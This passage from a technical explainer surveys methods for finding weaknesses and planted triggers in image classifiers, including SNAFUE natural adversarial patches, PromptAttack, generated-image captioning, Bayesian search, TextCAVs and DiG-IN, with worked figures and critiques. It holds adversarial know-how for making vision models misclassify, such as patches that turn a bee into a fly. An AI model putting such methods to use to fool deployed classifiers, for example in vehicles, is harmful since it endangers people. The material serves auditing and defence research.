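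Mu and Andreas started from a neuron and then found which classes it affected, as did Hernandez and colleagues. With this approach, someone who wants to know what could make a network mistake a pedestrian for a traffic light would have to examine neurons until they found a relevant one.

### The bee and the traffic light

In 2021, Casper and colleagues started from the error instead. They had synthesised patches that made a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies. The patches contained coloured balls that looked much like the coloured circles of a traffic light, so the team pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph, but it gave "fly" 97% after the traffic light was added.

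This result supports the interpretation because the synthesised patches and the photograph of the traffic light have little in common except what a person can see. The search had adjusted the patches to fool the network, so they could have worked through a hidden pattern unrelated to coloured balls. But if they had worked only that way, there would be no reason to expect an unadjusted photograph of a different object to have the same effect.

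The evidence is weaker than it seems from the two percentages. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches on 50 photographs of bees and showed the six photographs in which the probability of "fly" rose most. With that many attempts, some patch might have worked for an unrelated reason. A traffic light also has features besides coloured circles, such as its dark rectangular case. An engineer could try the same number of pictures of other objects, at the same size, and count how often they produce "fly".

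A copy/paste test can also give a negative result. Casper and colleagues synthesised patches that made an image model classify traffic lights as flies, then tried to cause the same error with pictures of bees. They later reported that the bee pictures did not cause it.

### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated this process in 2022 with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. A person no longer has to look at the synthesised patches and think of a similar object, because the program looks for natural pictures that the network represents in a similar way. For one source class and one target class, it works as follows:

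1. Synthesise 30 patches that make the network mistake the source class for the target, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
3. Weight the activations of the synthetic patches to emphasise what the successful ones have in common.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural picture and each synthetic patch.
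5. Discard every natural picture for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest classes, and take the 300 remaining pictures that are most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into the source class's 50 validation images, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability the most.

The natural pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, TinyImageNet and two collections that include many materials and textures. The sizes given for the collections add up to 20,000 fewer pictures than the stated total. The pictures need no labels, and the program has to compute their activations only once for each network. Pasting all 265,457 pictures into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for every pair of classes, while testing 300 pictures takes 15,000 runs. Most of the computing time goes into synthesising the patches.

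Step 3 uses two sets of weights. The first set has one weight for each activation, and reduces the influence of activations that vary a lot across the synthetic patches. If activation j has the average μ and the standard deviation s, its weight is

wⱼ = 1 − s / μ, or 0 if s is larger than μ

Suppose one activation has the values 4, 5 and 6 across three synthetic patches. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the weight is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Another activation has the values 0, 0 and 9. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 5.2, so the weight is 0. The 9 was probably incidental, because the other two patches fooled the network without it.

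These weights can change which natural picture ranks first. The third patch has the activations (6, 9), which become (4.8, 0) after weighting. Compare it with two natural pictures:

| Natural picture's activations | Similarity before weighting | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| (1, 9) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

But the weights can also make the search miss a real weakness. Suppose five of the ten synthetic patches show coloured balls and the other five show something blue. If an activation that responds to coloured balls is 6 in the first five and 0 in the rest, its average is 3 and its standard deviation is about 3.2, so its weight is 0. The activation for blue gets the same weight, so the search misses both features even though both can fool the network.

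The second set has one weight for each synthetic patch, and is meant to give the more effective patches more influence. If pasting in patch i raises the target's probability by δᵢ on average, its weight is

hᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

where δ_min and δ_max are the smallest and largest rises. Rises of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The program multiplies all of a patch's activations by its weight.

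As written, however, this step only removes the least effective patch, whose activations all become 0. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so the patch with a weight of 0.5 counts as much as the one with a weight of 1. To give better patches more influence, a user could multiply the similarities by the weights instead.

### Results for similar and dissimilar classes

Casper and colleagues first checked whether SNAFUE could, without human help, reproduce the earlier attacks on ImageNet networks. They knew of nine successful attacks, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own 2021 experiments. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases the patches showed features similar to the ones humans had found, and some features were new.

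They then ran a much larger search on a ResNet-18. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs. They also paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related classes, such as street signs and fire engines, to see whether the method worked for very different classes. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and a vehicle that fails to recognise a pedestrian could kill someone.

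They defined the success rate as the share of images classified as the target with the patch, minus the share classified that way without it. If the network classifies 30 of 50 envelopes as "carton" with the patch and two of them as "carton" without the patch, the success rate is 60% − 4%, or 56%.

| | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches found | 50,000 | 1,000 |
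| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |

For similar classes, the best patch for each pair reached 50% in 963 of the 5,000 pairs (19%). The results for clothing and traffic were much worse, with only one patch in 1,000 reaching 50%, even though the synthetic patches usually did. The experiment doesn't show whether natural pictures that confuse such different classes are rare or SNAFUE is bad at finding them.

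The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks. SNAFUE returns ten patches for each pair and tries each on 50 images, which gives it 500 chances to cause at least one error. Some images of one class are already close to being mistaken for a similar class, and almost any change might be enough to cause the error.

The success rates may also be slightly too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and SNAFUE uses all of them to choose the best ten patches out of 300. If the success rates come from the same images, some of the chosen patches will have done well partly by luck. An engineer could avoid this bias by testing the final ten on new photographs.

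As a control for the similar classes, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and kept the same proportion after testing. The figure was 10.4% for these patches and 6.9% for SNAFUE's. Pasting in a piece of a tricycle would therefore be a better way than SNAFUE to make the network mistake a bicycle for a tricycle.

SNAFUE is still useful because it discards pictures that look like the target to the network. It is unsurprising when a piece of a tricycle makes the network answer "tricycle", but a picture of a child that does the same reveals a weakness. The pictures SNAFUE keeps were about two thirds as effective as pieces of the target. However, the control shows that a high success rate is not enough to identify a weakness. Someone has to look at the patch to check that it doesn't simply show part of the target.

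The control also does not show how much the embeddings contribute. When Casper and colleagues tested more natural pictures in the last step, the best ten improved, so part of SNAFUE's success comes from trying many candidates. Testing 300 randomly chosen pictures that do not show the target would help separate the effect of the embeddings from the effect of trying many candidates.

By contrast, varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference, probably because many of the patches were redundant. A user can therefore save time by making fewer, and making more may not reveal any new weaknesses. Casper and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make the patches more varied.

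A patch's effect can also depend on its position. SNAFUE pastes patches at random positions, so a patch that works only next to the main object, or only on top of it, may get a low average. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tests position much more thoroughly, though with optimised patches instead of natural pictures. It pastes ten patches at three sizes into all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, moving them two pixels at a time. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 50-pixel patch would have 88 × 88, or 7,744, positions. That is far too many to test for 300 candidates, but an engineer could use a coarser grid on the final ten to find where each one works.

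### Describing what the patches have in common

SNAFUE returns ten pictures, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step too, using BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each picture and ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise the ten captions in one.

The summaries were correct for a set of cats and a set of children. For a set of black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colours, and for red and orange cars it mentioned only vehicles, mainly cars. For a set of pictures with parallel lines, ChatGPT found no clear common theme. Casper and colleagues concluded that a person was clearly better at summarising the sets.

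The mistakes matter because the missing detail may be the cause of the error. An engineer who read "vehicles" might test a blue van, see no effect and conclude that the weakness wasn't real. BLIP captioned each picture separately, so if it left out the colour, ChatGPT couldn't recover it. Current models can process all ten pictures together, which avoids this problem.

### How the search fails

SNAFUE can find only triggers that appear in its collection of pictures, so it will miss a company's logo or a particular sticker if no picture shows it. Users can add any pictures, including ones generated by a program, but they have to think of them first.

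The search can also miss a trigger that is in the collection. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on the ResNet-50 with the fork trigger and the other planted faults. In one test, they added the network's four patch triggers, such as the smiley, to the natural pictures, but only two appeared in the final ten. These triggers are so reliable that they would probably have ranked highest if they had reached the last step, so the search probably filtered out the other two earlier.

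The filter in step 5 is one possible cause. The network had learned to label almost any image with a smiley as a bullfrog, so it may also rank "bullfrog" highly for a picture of the smiley alone. The filter would then discard the smiley as if it were a picture of a frog. An engineer searching for planted triggers should therefore check the discarded pictures. If the network ranks "bullfrog" highly for a picture but a person sees no frog in it, the picture is a good candidate for a trigger.

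Sometimes the filter is not strict enough. In a search for patches that make the network mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. These reveal little about the network, since the two kinds of elephant look so similar.

In other cases, the pictures are hard to interpret. The patches that made the network mistake damselflies for dragonflies had no obvious feature in common. Several of the patches for a pair of dog breeds, redbone and vizsla, showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these could have been the cause. To find out which, the engineer would have to paste in pictures that show only one of them, such as a patch of grass without a dog.

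### Errors from the data and errors from the representation

The weaknesses that SNAFUE found seem to have two origins. Pictures of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and pictures of young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biased training data. Presumably many of the training photos of cartons included cats, and many of those of tricycles included children. A network can lower its training error by using the cat as evidence of a carton, so it may learn to do this even if training works as intended.

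That explanation doesn't fit some of the other errors. Black and white birds made the network answer "killer whale", parallel lines made it answer "spatula", and red or orange cars made it answer "fiddler crab". Few photographs of fiddler crabs are likely to include a car. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents the cars and the crabs similarly, perhaps because both are red or orange. The baseball and the shark's mouth are probably another example. Carter and colleagues also found that noodles made the network more likely to mistake a frying pan for a wok. This error looks more like a result of biased data, as they suspected that the training images showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

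An engineer with the training data can check for bias by looking through the target class for the suspicious object. Without the data, the engineer can try the same altered image on other networks trained on the same collection. Mu and Andreas compared their ResNet-18 with three other networks. When they turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, several of the networks changed their answer to "grotto", which suggests a bias in the data. The igloo in the corridor did not fool the networks consistently, so Mu and Andreas attributed that error to their particular ResNet-18. The check is not conclusive, because networks with similar designs may make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the data.

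The difference affects how an engineer should search. Someone who browses photographs of cartons might notice the cats and guess that they matter. But browsing photographs of fiddler crabs would not suggest testing a red car, so finding that kind of error requires a search that uses the network itself.

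## Searching combinations of described attributes with text-to-image models

Someone who can only send a model images and read its answers cannot use SNAFUE, but can use a text-to-image generator to make test pictures. The searcher lists attributes that might matter, such as object type, colour, setting and weather, and turns each combination into a prompt, for example "a red van on a beach in the snow". The generator makes several pictures for each prompt, and the searcher looks for prompts whose pictures the tested model often misclassifies. Nobody has to label the pictures, because the prompt already gives the correct class, and the prompt also serves as a description of any weakness found.

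### Covering every pair of values with 16 prompts

Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and a sixth raises that to 4,096. Software testers have long handled the same problem by choosing a small set of tests that includes every pair of values from different attributes. The 16 prompts below do this for cars. Each cell gives the setting, the weather and the viewpoint.

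| | Red | Blue | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | city, sun, front | forest, fog, above | desert, snow, side | beach, rain, rear |
| SUV | forest, rain, side | city, snow, rear | beach, fog, front | desert, sun, above |
| Sedan | desert, fog, rear | beach, sun, side | city, rain, above | forest, snow, front |
| Cabriolet | beach, snow, above | desert, rain, front | forest, sun, rear | city, fog, side |

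Each pair of values from different attributes, such as fog and a side view, appears in exactly one cell. Covering every pair requires at least 16 prompts, because type and colour alone have 16 pairs.

The table includes a red van, a van in the snow and a red cabriolet in the snow, but no red van in the snow. A model that fails only on red vans in the snow can therefore pass all 16 prompts. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attributes and 64 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 640 triples of values. Each prompt contains ten triples and no two prompts share one, so the table covers 160, a quarter of the total. Covering every triple takes at least 64 prompts, and a well-chosen set of 64 is enough.

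How many attributes to combine depends on how many a typical failure needs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures in its studies, and that nearly all involved no more than six. It recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. Those studies looked at ordinary programs, where a bug may depend on an explicit condition such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2". The same limit may not hold for a classifier, because it adds up evidence from the whole picture, so many attributes can each contribute a little to an error.

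### PromptAttack

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used this kind of coverage in PromptAttack, a method described in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. They tested five ImageNet classifiers: VGG16, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles. Their prompts for minivans combined four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, for 18,720 combinations. A program selected 1,230 that together include every triple of attribute values. That is close to the minimum, since colour, weather and background alone have 1,170 triples. The openly available generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each selected prompt, a total of 19,680 instead of the 299,520 needed for all combinations.

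To look for errors towards a particular class, PromptAttack ranks prompts by the median probability that the classifier gives that class across each prompt's 16 pictures. The median keeps a few badly drawn pictures from affecting the ranking, but it can also hide a trigger that works only some of the time. With the fork trigger, only about five of 16 pictures might get a cicada probability near 100%, so the median would be near zero and the prompt would look harmless. Someone looking for planted triggers should also count the errors for each prompt.

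Metzen and colleagues measured error rates for some of the highest-ranked prompts on 400 pictures each:

| Prompt describes | Wrong class | More errors | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear view, small orange minivan, snowy forest | Snowplow | VGG16, 25% | ConvNeXt-B, 1% |
| Front view, minivan, people, sunshine | Pickup | ViT-L/32, 24% | ResNet-50, 15% |
| Front view, large green minivan, house, lightning | Police van | ResNet-50, 17% | ViT-B/16, 5% |

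The larger samples matter because the search picks the worst of 1,230 results. Even if every prompt had a true error rate of 2%, four or five would show at least three errors in 16 pictures by chance. Comparing networks also helps check whether the pictures match their prompts. ConvNeXt-B classified nearly all the supposed minivans in the snowy forest correctly, so the pictures probably do show minivans and VGG16's errors are probably real.

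The snowplow error needed several attributes at once. Metzen and colleagues started with a plain rear view of a minivan and tested four changes: making the van small, making it orange, adding snow and adding a forest. Each change alone led ViT-B/16 to classify at most 3% of the pictures as snowplows, but all four together raised this to 30% (300 of 1,000). They suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often appear in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plow.

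They also found 16 real photographs that matched the snowplow prompt. Each network classified six to eight of them as snowplows, so the weakness isn't just a product of the generator. ConvNeXt-B made the error on six of the 16 photographs but only 1% of the generated pictures, so an error rate on generated pictures can be a poor estimate of the rate on real ones.

A second search looked for groups of people that two ImageNet-21k classifiers confused with apes. It tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background. For old African men with long hair, MLP-Mixer-B/16 scored "ape" above "homo" in 25% of the pictures, and a larger version did so in 3%. Both classified pictures from a neutral prompt correctly. The test compared only those two scores, as the appendix to *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* explains, so the top-scoring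 class among the network's thousands may have been neither.

Metzen and colleagues tested whether PromptAttack could find a weakness they already knew about. They built classifiers from CLIP that told cars from trucks, and modified each one to fail on a single combination of colour, background and car type. With 16 pictures per prompt, PromptAttack ranked the 100 combinations almost as well as possible. This was a fairly easy test, because the list of attributes included the exact values that defined the weakness. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better as the generator than two newer versions, apparently because it followed the prompts more closely.

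### Captioning the failures and drawing them again

PromptAttack can only test a snowy forest if somebody has put "snowy" and "forest" on the list. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did without a list and took their descriptions from the failures themselves:

1. The generator Imagen draws many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
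2. The program keeps the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, ignoring confusions between closely related classes.
3. A captioning model, Flamingo, describes the failures in a few short sentences.
4. Imagen draws new pictures from the caption, and the program checks whether the classifier fails on them more often than on the originals.
5. The program tries each sentence of the caption separately, then drops adjectives, to find a shorter description that still causes failures.

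One caption said that the background was blurred, the fly was in focus, it was on a yellow flower and the background was green. Step 5 reduced this to "it is on a flower". Wiles and colleagues ran the procedure on a ResNet-50 for three pairs of classes. Each time, they generated pictures until 20 had produced the chosen wrong class:

| True class and added detail | Wrong class | Rate without the detail | Rate with it |
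|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The flower made the bee error about 500 times as likely, and the net made the fence error about 3,700 times as likely. Those multiples are so large partly because the errors were extremely rare to begin with. Even on a flower, fewer than one fly in 100 was mistaken for a bee. Because the errors were so rare, it took 1.4 million pictures of flies to collect the first 20 bee errors.

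The generated pictures were also unusually easy to classify. The network got 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test images wrong, but only 0.48% of the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical, conservative pictures than photographers take. The generator also draws the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than some of the error rates in the table. Some of the network's apparent errors may therefore be correct answers, such as "bee" for a picture of a bee that was generated from a prompt for a fly on a flower.

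They therefore repeated the test with another generator, DALL-E 2, and with real photographs from Google Image Search. With 30 DALL-E 2 pictures per prompt, the flower raised the number of bee errors from zero to nine. With 30 photographs per query, bee errors rose from zero to two, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from zero to four. The photographs show the same pattern, but there are too few of them to be conclusive.

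A person can sometimes improve on the automatic description. When Wiles and colleagues generated images of Persian cats walking in snow, the snow leopard error was five times as common as it was against a green background. The program had not found this, probably because Imagen seldom adds snow unless the prompt mentions it.

Metzen and colleagues measured the same problem with Stable Diffusion. They generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car." and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. The rarest combination appeared in fewer than one picture in 10,000. When the prompts named the attributes, every combination made up at least one picture in 200. A plain prompt for a goose would hardly ever produce a picture that includes a fork, so the open-ended search is better suited to finding natural failures involving common surroundings than to finding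 a planted trigger.

Comparing networks can help distinguish a trojan from an ordinary weakness. In one experiment, Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random initialization, also misclassified 78% of them. A weakness shared by separately trained networks is unlikely to be a trojan, unless someone poisoned the training data for both.

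### Using earlier results to choose the next prompt

Coverage fixes all the prompts in advance, so half the remaining pictures still show daytime scenes even after the searcher discovers that the model does badly at night. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses each prompt based on the previous results. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a general technique suited to problems where every measurement takes a lot of time or computation. The technique fits a model that is quick to run to the measurements so far and uses it to decide what to measure next.

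They tested a ViT-B/16 that classified pictures as dog or not dog, with more than 99% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. They listed four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints, then removed impossible combinations such as a sunny night, which left 1,032. The search starts with ten random combinations and fits a Lasso linear model, which predicts accuracy by adding up an effect for each attribute value. For example, if the linear model starts from 95% and subtracts 5 points for night and 12 for a blue dog, it predicts 78% for a blue dog at night. The search then tests the combination that looks most likely to give lower accuracy than the lowest found so far, adds the result to its data and refits the linear model.

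To compare search strategies fairly, Le Coz and colleagues first tested every combination with 50 pictures, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Accuracy was 98% for a white dog seen from the side on a sunny beach and 66% for a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% after testing 30% to 40% of the combinations (the paper gives both "about 300" and "about 40%", which would be 413). At about 12 minutes per combination, this saves at least 120 hours compared with testing them all.

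Coverage did little better than choosing combinations at random. Le Coz and colleagues say that one of their sets, with 61 combinations, covers every triple, but colour, location and viewpoint alone have 168 triples, so the set can have covered only pairs. Coverage guarantees that the search tries every pair or triple once. For someone looking for a single rare trigger, this matters more than collecting as many bad combinations as possible, which coverage does not aim to do.

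A model that adds up separate effects could easily miss such a trigger. Each change to the minivan alone caused snowplow errors in at most 3% of the pictures, so adding up the four effects would predict about 3%, but the actual rate was 30%. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the others. A searcher could start with a covering set instead of ten random combinations and let the optimiser choose the rest. A searcher with access to the weights can also use gradients to guide the choice of words and pictures.

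### Having a model propose the attributes

Several recent methods use language models to extend the list. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model combines general knowledge with descriptions of image regions to suggest situations in which an object detector might fail. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then searches the images for those situations.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a tree of attributes written by an expert and uses a vision-language model to add to it. One test used a driving network that should not accelerate when a vehicle is close in front. An image-editing model replaced that vehicle in pictures the network had handled correctly and left the rest of the scene unchanged. When the network then accelerated, the vision-language model compared the two pictures and described what had changed. The program grouped similar descriptions,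 such as "blue" and "dark blue", and used the most common groups to choose the next edits. It found that changing the vehicle's colour to green, blue or teal consistently caused failures. The expert had listed green and blue but not teal.

Editing a picture isolates an attribute better than drawing a new one, because the two versions should differ in little else. But the most common description among the failures need not be the cause. Blue appeared in 69% of the pairs that SeFaR analysed. If the editing model had painted 69% of all the vehicles blue, including those that caused no failure, blue vehicles would cause failures no more often than the rest. The next round gives better evidence because it changes vehicles specifically to blue and measures how often the network fails.

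The tree can also cause the search to miss a weakness. Mozumder and colleagues tested a network that marks big rocks in pictures from Mars rovers. The network made no errors when they asked the editing model for a general change of weather, but it missed rocks when they asked for a dust storm, which an expert had put on the list. A program that explored only the branches where the general request had caused errors would not have tried the dust storm.

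### What the generator cannot draw

The search does not test the classifier on combinations the generator cannot draw, however complete the list is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, mapped these gaps by applying the same kind of search to image generators. They started with a vocabulary written by a language model and added terms from two existing datasets, reaching 758 objects and 437 attributes. Their program, FailureAtlas, prompts the generator for each object alone, then with one attribute, then with two. The generator draws 25 pictures for each combination, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an "error slice".

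FailureAtlas never adds attributes to a combination that has already failed. If the generator cannot draw a dog, the program doesn't ask for a jumping dog. This makes the search affordable and leaves only the smallest combinations that fail. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the count was:

| Prompt contains | Combinations tested | Error slices |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 |
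| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 |

The search took about 11 million pictures. The total number of error slices it finds is a poor measure of a generator's quality, because a better generator fails later in the search and leaves more combinations to test. SDXL Turbo, a newer model, had 439,942 error slices, but there were only 91 objects it could not draw, compared with 162 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

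The total also depends on the judge, which agreed with people on about 96% of objects but only 84% to 86% of attributes. If the generator drew an attribute correctly every time and the judge wrongly rejected 15% of the pictures, the chance that fewer than 20 of 25 pictures passed would still be about one in six. Some of the 247,430 slices are therefore probably due to the judge's mistakes, though it may also have passed some bad pictures.

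Some of the things that generators fail to draw are ordinary. Stable Diffusion 1.5 struggled with a sitting zebra, and SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter. Flux.1-dev, a later model, often failed to make a camera grey. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists other common problems, including written text, limbs, facial expressions and reversed roles, such as a unicorn riding a man. A classifier could have a weakness in any of these situations, and a searcher who assumed that the images matched their prompts would record a pass for something the generator never drew.

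The search is also limited to attributes that can be put into words. Metzen and colleagues point out that some groups of images share a geometric layout that is hard to describe in a prompt. Many planted triggers are hard to describe too. A prompt can easily include a fork or a smiley once someone thinks of it, but it can't specify the exact colours and edges of an arbitrary sticker. A searcher who suspects a sticker can paste candidate stickers onto generated pictures, but has to find the candidates some other way.

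## Using the model's gradients to choose words and generated images

Searches over listed attributes use the classifier only to count its errors on finished pictures. A searcher who also has the network's weights can compute how a slight change to a word or picture would change a class's score, and use that to choose what to try next, without having to guess in advance that snow or forks might matter.

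### Turning a word into a direction

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) takes the least compute of these methods and generates no pictures. It measures how strongly a model's score for a class responds to a word. It needs only the word itself, such as "fork", which CLIP's text network can turn into an embedding, whereas an older technique, TCAV, needed a set of example pictures for every concept.

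That embedding is no use to the suspect network as it stands, since the network represents images with different numbers. Nicolson and colleagues therefore train two linear maps. One, h, converts CLIP embeddings into the suspect network's activations, and the other, g, converts them back. They run photographs through both models and adjust the maps to reduce

‖h(C) − A‖² + ‖g(A) − C‖²

where C is CLIP's embedding of a photograph and A is the list of activations the same photograph produces in the suspect network. Words have no activations of their own to compare with, so a further penalty applies when an embedding, of a photograph or a text, goes through h and back through g and comes out changed. For ImageNet, they trained the maps on 20% of the training images.

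The direction for a word c is then v_c = h(CLIP(c)), and the sensitivity of class k to the word is

S = ∇z_k · v_c

which is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in that direction. In the last layer before the logits, the gradient ∇z_k is simply the list of weights for class k, so the calculation needs no image. Once the maps exist, testing another word takes one pass through CLIP's text network and one multiplication. The searcher can try thousands of words, and Nicolson and colleagues had a language model write the list by asking what usually appears around each ImageNet class, what parts it has and what broader category it belongs to.

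For an ordinary ResNet-50, the top words for "bullfrog" were nearly all kinds of frog, toad and turtle, and those for "bucket" included "diaper pail" and "watering can". A trigger would have to outrank such words to be noticed. In the 2024 competition, Nicolson therefore ranked words by the difference between the trojaned network's sensitivity and that of an ordinary pretrained network, as Casper and colleagues describe. Suppose each network has only two activations, the word vectors are the same in both, and the weights for "cicada" are (0.5, 2.0) in the trojaned network and (0.5, 0.1) in the reference model:

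| Word | Direction | Trojaned network | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect wing | (4, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Fork | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.71 |

"Insect wing" ranks first in the trojaned network, but the subtraction removes it and leaves "fork". Nicolson named all four secret triggers in the competition. The subtraction makes sense only if the two networks' sensitivities are on a similar scale. This was likely in the competition, where a short extra round of training had planted the trojans, but it is less likely for two networks with different designs.

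Without a reference model, a person who knows the subject can look for words that do not belong. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. They removed from the training set every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by sensitivity. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 concerned support devices and only two concerned the disease. For a network trained on the full data, 13 concerned support devices and 28 concerned the disease.

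The test scores would not have exposed the problem. The biased network's AUC for atelectasis was 0.68 on ordinary test images, compared with 0.73 for the sound network, but it reached 0.81 on test images with the same bias. Someone who saw only the sound network's list, with its 13 device sentences, might wrongly suspect a fault. Nicolson and colleagues say that unexpected words can come from the network itself, from errors in h or from noise in the gradients, and that it is difficult to tell which.

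Another way to avoid needing a reference model is to compare how much a network relies on a feature with how often that feature accompanies the class. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies this idea to vision transformers. It uses the weights to measure how strongly two features are connected, and flags strong connections between features that are rarely active together. In a ViT-B/16, it found connections between graffiti and "freight car" and between bird feeders and "hummingbird", without a person inspecting any pictures.

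TextCAVs relies on CLIP's embeddings to represent concepts accurately. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images with and without a given concept, and in 40% to 50% of cases the images without it scored higher. The direction for "fork" may therefore partly represent plates and tables. The map h also needs examples of how the suspect network responds to the trigger. At the rate the fork detector found, a fifth of ImageNet's training images would include about 170 with forks. If the trigger is a sticker that appears in none of the images, h can only extrapolate from other things, and the resulting direction may have little to do with the trigger.

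### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

Some weaknesses are hard to put into words, so *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) searches for images instead. It uses Stable Diffusion with a sampling procedure that adds no randomness after the initial noise. The image is then a fixed function of that noise, the embedding of the prompt, and the embedding of an empty prompt. The generator uses the empty prompt as a baseline and exaggerates the difference that the real prompt makes.

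DiG-IN follows the gradient from the classifier's output back through the picture and every denoising step to these inputs. To compare classifiers f and g on class y, it looks for the inputs whose picture x has the largest value of

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f and p_g are the two classifiers' probabilities. If f gives "steel arch bridge" 99% and g gives it 2%, the value is 0.97. A typical picture of the class scores near zero because both classifiers recognise it, so this objective pushes the search away from typical pictures.

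Each picture in *DiG-IN* takes 15 rounds of optimisation with 25 denoising steps each, or 375 in all. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them when it calculates the gradient. The search could also end in an adversarial pattern that no person would notice, so the program averages the loss over 16 altered copies of the picture, each with random pieces cut out and a little noise added.

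Augustin and colleagues compared a CLIP classifier with the ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-B. Their search found that CLIP classified waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge", spoons on wooden tables as "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" on a starry background as the key on a keyboard. In each case the picture matched words in the class name but did not show the object. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with another network made little difference, which suggests that the errors come from CLIP.

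They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for real pictures like the generated ones. Many real stone bridges and spoons on wooden tables produced the same errors. The evidence was weaker for the other two classes, because ConvNeXt-B also gave some waffles a high probability of "waffle iron" and few real pictures matched the space bar. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP labelled seven of the 50 viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges. The images that caused these errors were already in the test set, but someone had to think of checking the viaducts to find them.

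The method can also generate pictures that maximise the activation of one neuron. Four neurons in one network all seemed to respond to water, but the generated pictures showed a different kind of water for each. Pictures made for one of these neurons activated it at 18.0 on average, while pictures made for the other three activated it at 1.4 at most. This version of the method needs training images, because it chooses a starting prompt by having another model list the objects in the five that activate the neuron most.

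One variant of the search starts from a real photograph and may change the background but must keep the main object nearly the same. One neuron that contributed to "fiddler crab" responded to sand. In one photograph, adding sand raised the probability of "fiddler crab" from 93% to 99%, and removing it lowered the probability to 4%, although the crab was still there. In a photograph of a grey whale, a similar search for jets of water, a feature of "fireboat", raised the probability of "fireboat" from 0% to 97%. These are selected examples, but they show the sort of failure an engineer wants to find, where the background alone can produce the wrong class.

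Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's response came from outside the main object. The share was 77% to 86% for four neurons that earlier researchers had labelled as responding to backgrounds, and 31% to 50% for four labelled as responding to the object. The search probably raised all eight figures, because it could change only the background.

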